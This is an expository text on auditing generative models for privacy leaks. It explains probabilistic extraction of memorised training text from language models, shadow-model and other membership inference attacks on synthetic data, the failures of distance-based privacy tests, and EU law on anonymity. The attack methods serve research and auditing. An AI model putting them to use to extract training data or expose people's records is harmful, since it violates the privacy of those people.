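A generated face can look exactly like someone who was not in the model's training data. *Coincidental Generation* (Suchow and Gürkan, 2023) argues that this happens with every synthetic portrait, because there are so many people and faces vary in so few ways. Generators use hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe a face, but studies of human perception suggest that people distinguish faces along only 7 to 12 dimensions.

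If N faces are spread evenly through a space of volume 1 with D dimensions, the average distance from a face to its nearest neighbour is roughly

(1/N)^(1/D)

The table applies this formula to the 70,000 photographs in a popular training set and to the 7.8 billion people alive when Suchow and Gürkan wrote.

| Dimensions | Nearest of 70,000 | Nearest of 7.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
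| 12 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Expanding the comparison from the training set to everyone in the world brings the nearest face about five times closer in 7 dimensions, but would make almost no difference in 100, for the same reason that distances between records with many attributes become nearly equal.

A portrait captures someone's likeness if this distance, multiplied by viewers' sensitivity to differences between faces, is below a threshold c. Suchow and Gürkan estimate N and D, but not viewers' sensitivity or c, which depends on who is looking. The formula therefore shows that look-alikes get closer as the population grows, but not that every portrait has one close enough. Suchow and Gürkan also count everyone who has lived or ever will, so the look-alike may be dead or not yet born, and unable to object.

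Suchow and Gürkan also gave 1,000 synthetic portraits to a commercial system that recognises celebrities, and it matched 144 of them to someone. In about 15 per cent of those matches, or roughly 2 per cent of all the portraits, the system was more confident about the synthetic face than about real photographs of the same celebrity. They treat every match as a coincidence, but a few could be copies if some of those celebrities were in the generator's training data.

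Resemblance alone can't distinguish the two. If a portrait's closest look-alike is equally likely to be anyone alive, the chance that this person is among 70,000 training faces is about 1 in 111,000. Someone who recognises himself in a generated face therefore has little reason to think the model trained on his photograph. To detect memorisation, an auditor would again have to compare people in the training data with similar people outside it. The stranger may still suffer if others take the portrait for him, but the training data contains no photograph of him to remove.

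### Probabilities in place of distances

Language models allow an auditor to avoid distances altogether. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use these probabilities to calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a given training text. They split the text into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix and multiply the probabilities of the true tokens that follow:

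p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × …

If the model produces the suffix with probability p in one draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can calculate p in a single pass, without generating any text. Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

In one of their examples, the suffix had 50 tokens and p was 16.2 per cent, so a user would need about six draws on average to obtain it. The suffix would appear at least once in six draws 65 per cent of the time, and in 17 draws 95 per cent of the time.

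This passage would have appeared safe under the usual test, which runs the model once and always takes the most probable next token. The model got the first 36 tokens right, but the true 37th token ranked second, and the rest of the output then diverged from the passage. Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that this kind of test leaves around 90 per cent of partially memorised training data unexamined.

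Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect over 50 tokens.

| Probability of each true token | p for 50 tokens | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 210,000 |

Of the measures so far, p is the closest counterpart for a generative model to T/c for a partially synthetic file. The prefix stands for what the intruder already knows, and p is the chance that a random output contains the rest of the record. The auditor needs neither a radius nor a row that belongs to the target. If 40 of 1,000 outputs reproduce Anna's sentence, p is about 4 per cent, so copying raises her score. An intruder who can check the answers elsewhere, for example by dialling a phone number, needs only one correct output among many.

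The result depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. An auditor who prompts with the first half of Anna's letter assumes that the intruder has it, and a different prefix gives a different p. If the model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens, p is zero whenever the true continuation contains a token outside those 40. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no universal limit on n or p, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may not be acceptable for personal information.

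A high p also needs a baseline when the secret is short enough to guess. For Anna's income, the auditor can compare p with the probability of Emil's income after an equivalent prefix. Long passages are much harder to guess. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the method to books and counts an extraction as successful when p reaches a chosen minimum. It argues that reaching this minimum almost always means the model has memorised the passage. Lawyers now cite such results in court, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that their claims sometimes go beyond the evidence.

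*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that need not write from left to right. It multiplies the probabilities of the true tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in. The method is harder to apply to images because a model will almost never reproduce every pixel value exactly, so the auditor again has to decide how close an output must be to count as a match.

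An auditor who accepts near matches in text faces the same decision. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 million ways to change one token in a 50-token suffix, and each has its own probability. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, say that a reliable estimate from random sampling can take about 100,000 draws per passage. Their method searches for probable continuations and gives a lower bound on the risk, using about as much computation as 20 draws.

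Even with faster calculation, researchers must still decide what counts as a match. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* finds that reported memorisation rates depend strongly on arbitrary choices of matching rule. A rule that allows five changed words would accept a copy of Anna's letter with the wrong diagnosis but reject a paraphrase with the right one.

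## Do proximity scores agree with attacks that infer who was in the training data?

Proximity scores measure how close a model's outputs come to a person's record. A strong membership inference attack measures how much the outputs would change if the model had never seen that record. The two usually agree when a model copies whole records. Otherwise they often disagree, because one person's record can change the synthetic data without any output being close to that record.

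### How a strong attack works

The strongest attacks on tables use *shadow models*, which are extra copies of the generator that the attacker trains. To attack Anna, the attacker needs her record, the generator's code and settings, and a supply of other records from the same population. The attack has four steps:

1. Draw many training sets from the other records, and add Anna's record to exactly half of them.
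2. Train a shadow model on each set and generate a synthetic file with it.
3. Turn each file into a list of features. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, count how many synthetic records match the target on random subsets of attributes, such as district alone or age and district together.
4. Train a classifier to tell from these features whether Anna's record was in the training set, then apply it to the released file.

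These features are also counts of records in a box, but each box is defined by an exact match on a few attributes, regardless of the others. The classifier learns which counts change when Anna is in the data, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a radius. The shadow files made without her provide a baseline specific to her.

For a single target, the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a file made with the target's record than to one made without it. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to four files made with Anna's record, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to four made without it. The file made with her record has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81.

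The *true positive rate at zero false positives* is the share of files made with her record that score above every file made without it. Here it is two out of four, or 50 per cent. When an attack targets many people in one file, both measures compare people instead of files. The second measure is useful because an attack can fail on most people and still show with certainty that a few were in the training data.

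### Leaky files that pass the distance tests

Yao and colleagues compared this attack with three distance tests that software companies use. A file passes the first test if its 5th percentile of distances to the closest training record is at least as large as a holdout set's. The second test makes the same comparison using the ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance. A file passes the third if it has no more exact matches with the training records than the holdout set does.

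They ran three generators on three tables, for nine setups and more than 10,000 synthetic files. The tables were Adult (US census records), a bank's marketing records and a sample of the UK census. The first generator drew every attribute independently, the second was a Bayesian network, which draws each attribute given a few others, and the third was CTGAN. In each setup they attacked the records of 100 unusual people, using 1,000 shadow models per person and another 1,000 models to test the attack.

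In seven of the nine setups, every file passed all three tests. The other two used the Bayesian network, and 12 per cent of its files failed at least one test on the UK census and 0.4 per cent on the bank records. Yet in most setups the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. On the UK census, the attack worked about as well on the files that passed as on all the files.

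Yao and colleagues had chosen these people because unusual records tend to be easy targets. To see whether ordinary people were safer, they attacked all 1,000 training records behind the Bayesian network's Adult files. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Every file had passed the tests, and the first test would have had the same result at any percentile from 0 to 10. Chance can't explain the 200, because with 500 files of each kind, the AUC for someone who left no trace would have a standard error of about 0.018. An AUC of 0.6 is more than five standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

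They also plotted each target's AUC against the average distance from the outputs to the training records and found no relationship. This is weaker evidence against distance scores than it seems, because each person's average came from files whose training sets differed by only one record, so it could hardly vary from person to person. The plot shows that a score for a whole file can't reveal who is exposed, but it doesn't test the distance from each person's own record to the nearest output.

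The results for diffusion models rest on less data. Yao and colleagues trained ten TabDDPM models and ten ClavaDDPM models, and generated one synthetic file with each. All 20 files passed the distance test. The researchers then attacked 200 training records and 200 other records per model, once using only the model's output and once with access to its internal parameters.

| Generator | Attacker's access | True positive rate at zero false positives | Correlation with average distance |
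|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | output only | above 5% on most files, above 10% on some | 0.47 |
| TabDDPM | whole model | above 20% on all ten | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | output only | above 5% on most files, above 10% on some | 0.10 |
| ClavaDDPM | whole model | above 20% on more than half | −0.03 |

The leak is real, because without one only about one of the 200 training records (0.5 per cent) would have scored above all 200 others by luck. The correlations are much weaker evidence. They should be clearly negative if greater distance meant more privacy, and none is. But with ten models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

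### The only person from Holland

The most exposed person in Yao and colleagues' nine setups was the only one in the Adult dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92 per cent of CTGAN's synthetic files when the model trained on this record and in none when the record was left out. An attacker who searched for the country would have an AUC of 0.96, yet every file passed all three distance tests. Reiter's file with four yes-or-no variables leaked in the same way, because a generator never produces a value that is missing from its training data.

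No radius around the whole record would reveal this. Suppose distance is the number of Adult's 15 attributes on which two records differ. A synthetic record that shares only the country with the target is at distance 14. Many synthetic Americans share the target's sex, race and type of employer, and are perhaps at distance 8 or 9. A ball large enough to contain the synthetic Dutch record would contain nearly the whole file, and changing that record's country to the United States would barely affect the count. Yao and colleagues found that the synthetic records with the revealing country were not the closest to the target.

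A box that requires only the right country would reveal the leak, and the shadow attack can include such a box among its features. An auditor could also search every attribute for values that only one real person has. Yao and colleagues accept that this check is possible, but point out that other leaks come from combinations of attributes, and an auditor would have to anticipate each combination.

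CTGAN retained one category but did not reproduce the person's age, job or income, so this leak isn't memorisation in the sense of outputs that cluster around a training record. The distance tests correctly found no near-copy in the file, while the attack correctly showed that the file revealed who was in the training data. The disagreement between proximity scores and attacks is therefore partly about whether the auditor wants to find near-copies or signs of membership.

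### Honest files that fail

The same tests can also reject a synthetic file generated without the training records. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, drew 1,000 synthetic files directly from a known two-dimensional distribution, and only 274 passed all three tests. All 1,000 passed the exact-match test, 48 per cent passed the test of closest distances and 38 per cent passed the ratio test. When they kept one synthetic file and randomly split the real records into training and holdout sets 1,000 times, the file passed 380 times.

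The 48 per cent is expected, because the synthetic file and the holdout set came from the same distribution and each was equally likely to have the larger 5th percentile. A rule that ignores chance will fail a safe file about half the time. This is a fault in the rule and doesn't show that distances are useless. An auditor could correct it by failing a file only when the difference is larger than chance would produce.

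Surprisingly, nearly all of Yao and colleagues' files passed a test that a perfect generator would fail about half the time. This is probably because their generators were imperfect and put most outputs farther from real people than a fresh sample would be. If so, poor quality helps a file pass, and traces of individual people don't lower the 5th percentile enough to make it fail.

Ganev and De Cristofaro also constructed files that pass the tests but obviously violate privacy. If an agency published the holdout set itself, the file would pass because the distances being compared would be identical, but it would expose half of the real people. Another file contained almost exact copies of every outlier in the training data. It passed because most of its rows were the same harmless value, so the 5th percentile of the distances did not reveal the copies.

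Publishing the scores can leak information, because distance scores are computed from the training records without added noise. Someone who can obtain scores for many slightly different files can work out which records the training data contain by comparing the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78 and 100 per cent of the outliers in their tests this way. Training the model with differential privacy didn't prevent it, because the information came from the scores rather than the model. With one file and one set of scores, they recovered 8 to 17 per cent of the outliers in the simplest census table they tried, with many wrong guesses, and none in the larger tables. Repeated access is therefore the main danger, and an agency can avoid it by not offering the scores as a service.

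### Where distances and attacks agree

*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) is useful here because it scores the same generators in several ways, including with an attack that needs less computation. The attack trains a generator twice, on two training sets that share some but not all of their records. It then trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic files apart and uses it to predict which training set each unshared real record came from. If the classifier does better than chance, each synthetic file carries traces of its own training records.

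This takes two training runs, compared with 1,200 for their shadow attack. It also needs no more extra data than the training set contains, while the shadow attack needed 20 to 74 times as much. All three authors work for Aindo, which sells one of the generators they tested. The table shows their average scores on Adult for the generators they also tested with a shadow attack. In every column, 50 is neutral and a higher score means more risk.

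| Generator | Distance score | ReMIA | Shadow attack on the most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 76.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Synthpop | 56.6 | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Aindo | 47.8 | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 34.0 | 60.7 | 80.3 |
| Adversarial random forest | 19.7 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| CTGAN | 12.5 | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 51.1 |

The distance score puts the generators in nearly the same order as the shadow attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. The exception is PrivBayes with a very loose privacy setting, which is almost as exposed as the Bayesian network but has a distance score of only 34. The cut-off at 50 fails because the random forest scores 19.7, which makes it look much safer than a fresh sample of real people, yet the attack succeeds against it.

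Results from seven generators on one table are not enough to restore confidence in distance scores. Across all the tables tested, even ReMIA had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shadow attack on the most unusual record, though the correlation was 0.64 for a typical record. A risk counted as detected when the score exceeded 50 in every repetition. The distance score detected a risk in 3 of 33 cases, and ReMIA did in 24. The shadow attack detected a risk to the most unusual record in 19 of 21 cases, and to a typical record in 9.

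The two groups also reached opposite verdicts on synthetic files from Bayesian networks trained on 1,000 Adult records. All of Yao and colleagues' files passed their distance tests, but Scassola and colleagues' distance score of 76.4 clearly flagged theirs. Yao and colleagues compared the 5th percentiles of two sets of distances, while Scassola and colleagues compared distances record by record. The networks' settings may also have differed. A report that a file passed a distance test is of little use unless it specifies the test.

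Distance scores work well when leaks consist of whole records. Scassola and colleagues made files in which a known share p of the rows were real training records and the rest were fresh records. A perfect attacker recognises the copied people and guesses about the others, so the best possible AUC is (1 + p)/2, or 0.60 if a fifth of the training records are in the file. All their measures, including the distance score, followed this formula.

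Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), some of whom also work for Aindo, planted risks in a similar way in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. They leaked known shares of real records, overfitted generators on purpose and varied the differential privacy budget. Most of the measures rose consistently with the planted risk, and roughly in proportion to it in the simplest tests. That is good evidence that these measures react to the kinds of leak the researchers planted, but the Dutch record was a kind nobody had planted.

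### Cheaper attacks and the radius count

Shadow attacks are slow because the attacker has to start again for each new target. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* reports that attacking ten people took between 5 and 21 hours on a 20-core machine, even with fairly simple generators. Most auditors could not train a thousand copies of a large image or language model.

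The result also depends on the attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three earlier attacks on the same outlier and the same generator, CTGAN, and obtained AUCs of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80. An auditor who had run only the weakest attack would have thought this person fairly safe.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, propose an attack that needs only the synthetic file and a reference set of m real records from the same population. It estimates the population's density p from the reference set, then adds the target x to that set and estimates the density again. The score is the total increase in log-probability for the ten synthetic records nearest to x. When m is large, it is approximately

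score(x) ≈ (1/(m + 1)) · Σ (K(s − x)/p(s) − 1), summed over the ten nearest synthetic records s

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when s is close to x. Each nearby output raises the score, and raises it more if few people in the population are like that output. The formula is in effect a radius count with a soft edge and a baseline, which are the repairs that the raw count needed.

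Ward and colleagues used a simulation to show when the extra work helps. They drew 500 training records, each with 40 independent attributes that followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1. They generated 500 outputs, about half of which were training records with added noise. When the noise was small, the distance from each person to the nearest output worked as well as any attack and identified about 40 per cent of the training records without a false positive. No attack could have done much better, because 250 copies made at random would include only about 39 per cent of the 500 people.

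With noise of standard deviation 1, a copy lay about √40 ≈ 6.3 from its original, roughly as far as the nearest unrelated record. The distance attack lost most of its power around this noise level, while the new attack still worked by combining weak evidence from several outputs. All the attacks failed once the noise exceeded about 1.5.

Ward and colleagues then compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic files from 35 tables and nine generators. Two of the attacks count outputs within a radius of the target. The last two columns average each attack's results over the 100 files with the most leakage, with a separate set of 100 for each measure.

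| Attack | Share of files where it had the highest AUC | Mean AUC | Mean true positive rate at zero false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local likelihood | 38.6% | 0.589 | 5.1% |
| Distance to nearest output, adjusted by a reference set | 12.0% | 0.570 | 3.7% |
| Distance to nearest output | 9.0% | 0.579 | 2.9% |
| Radius count, Monte Carlo version | 4.2% | 0.548 | 1.6% |
| Radius count, local neighbourhood version | 2.4% | 0.538 | 1.3% |

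The radius counts did better than guessing but were among the weakest attacks. In *Synth-MIA*, the other benchmark by Ward and colleagues, the local neighbourhood count also had the worst average AUC rank of ten attacks, although it ran in 0.05 seconds while the likelihood attack took 27. All these AUCs are far below the 0.8 that Yao and colleagues reached for some people, but this doesn't show that the files were safe. The AUCs are lower mainly because they average over ordinary people and the attacker doesn't know the generator.

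These benchmarks tested the count c, not the match probability T/c. T/c can't be scored the same way because outsiders have no T. Setting T to 1 for everyone would give 1/c, which would reverse the ranking except for people with no outputs nearby. An AUC of 0.54 would then become about 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The closest thing to a test of T/c is Lautraite and colleagues' attack on generators that build each output from one person. The attack linked far more records correctly than expected from the distance-based scores.

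*Synth-MIA* also compared the common holdout share with the success of the strongest attack on each file and found a correlation of 0.225, so the share accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in attack success. However, the average share was between 0.74 and 0.77 for every generator, even though 0.50 should be neutral. The benchmark split its data 80/20, and the unequal set sizes may have raised the share and hidden some of its relationship with real leaks.

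Taking the strongest of many attacks also introduces bias. The generator PATEGAN has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1, which limits an attack's true positive rate to about 2.7 times its false positive rate, plus a small δ. On the ten most exposed tables, attacks on PATEGAN had an average true positive rate of 19 per cent at zero false positives. Ward and colleagues conclude that even a strict guarantee can fail, but a genuine 19 per cent would point to a faulty implementation.

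Chance could also explain much of it. In a table of 500 records, their splits leave only 50 outsiders for the test, so on average 2 per cent of the training records would score above all 50 by chance. The best of ten independent attacks would average nearly 6 per cent, and choosing the ten worst tables raises the figure further.

### A probability of membership from distance

The density-estimator paper turns a distance into a probability for each person, which is close to what an auditor of memorised individuals wants. It measures how far known training records and known outsiders lie from their nearest synthetic records, and fits a smooth curve to each group's distances. For a person at distance d,

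P(member | d) = f_in(d) ÷ (f_in(d) + f_out(d))

where f_in and f_out are the heights of the two curves at d. On four tables and six generators, guesses based on this probability were right between 50 and 97.5 per cent of the time. The highest figure was for a Bayesian network trained on Texas hospital records, so distances alone can reveal a great deal about some files.

The paper reports that the method runs about 200,000 times faster than shadow models, but this does not show how well the attacks work. It also reports true positive rates of at least 10 per cent at a false positive rate of one in a million for a UK census file where overall accuracy was 50 per cent. The test included only about 85,000 records that were not in the training data, too few to measure a false positive rate that low.

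The formula assumes that members and outsiders are equally common. If only one in 100 people like Anna is in the data, a probability of 0.8 falls to about 0.04. The formula also gives a probability of membership rather than identification, because the attacker starts with Anna's whole record.

### When everyone is in the data

Snoke points out that membership inference measures a meaningful harm only if membership is both secret and sensitive, which is rare for files that cover a whole population, such as a national census or a register of all births. Everyone already assumes that a given person is in the census, so an attack that confirms it reveals nothing new.

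Other risks grow when the original data cover a whole population instead of a sample. A person whose combination of values is unique in a sample may share it with someone who wasn't surveyed, but a combination that is unique in a population file belongs to only one person. A synthetic file that shows which combinations are unique can therefore help an intruder single someone out. Snoke notes that neither membership attacks nor the usual attacks on attributes measure this risk.

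Auditors normally compare guesses about people in the data with guesses about similar people outside it, but a population file includes everyone, so they lose this baseline too. Snoke argues that agencies must instead decide as a matter of policy which inferences to accept, perhaps based on the size of the group or the potential harm. An agency could train its generator on a sample and use everyone else for comparison, but only if the resulting file still serves the people who need population data.

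An audit for memorisation can still use an attack here, because the audit doesn't depend on membership being secret. The auditor can train some models with Anna's record and some without it. If a classifier can tell the resulting files apart, her record influenced them strongly, and the auditor would then check whether they also reveal her income or diagnosis. But each test model is trained without somebody's record, so none is exactly the model the agency will release.

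### What an auditor may claim in law

European data protection law applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an assessor deciding whether a person is identifiable has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify that person, including the cost, the time required and the technology available. In 2014 a working party of the EU's data protection authorities named three risks that anonymisation must prevent: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring a person's attributes.

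Passing a distance test doesn't establish any of these. Ganev and De Cristofaro examined 12 synthetic data companies and found that almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, while five relied on similarity scores without offering differential privacy. They argue that data whose privacy rests only on such scores can't count as anonymous, since an attacker who rebuilds a record can single a person out and link records. They add that failing to find a privacy violation doesn't prove there isn't one.

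The legal standard also doesn't cover everything the strongest attack can do. A shadow attacker needs the target's whole record, similar data and the generator's settings. Ward and colleagues argue that an agency can defeat such attacks by withholding the settings, so audits should assume an attacker who sees only the released file. That may be a fair reading of "reasonably likely" for one file, but it isn't a reason to use a weaker attack when looking for memorisation. Computing time is a poor reason to avoid the stronger attack on small tables, because one machine can attack ten people in less than a day.

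In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board stated that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting training data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant given the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities decide case by case. The Board counts resistance to membership inference, reconstruction and similar attacks as relevant evidence, but it sets no limit for a distance, a radius count or an AUC. An auditor can therefore report which attacks were run, what the attacker knew, which people were targeted and how often the attacks succeeded, but no such result shows by itself that a model is anonymous.

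The legal definition of personal data is also changing. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Under such a test, the same synthetic file could be personal data for the hospital that holds the training records but not for a researcher who downloads it, so auditors have to state in their claims who will receive the file.
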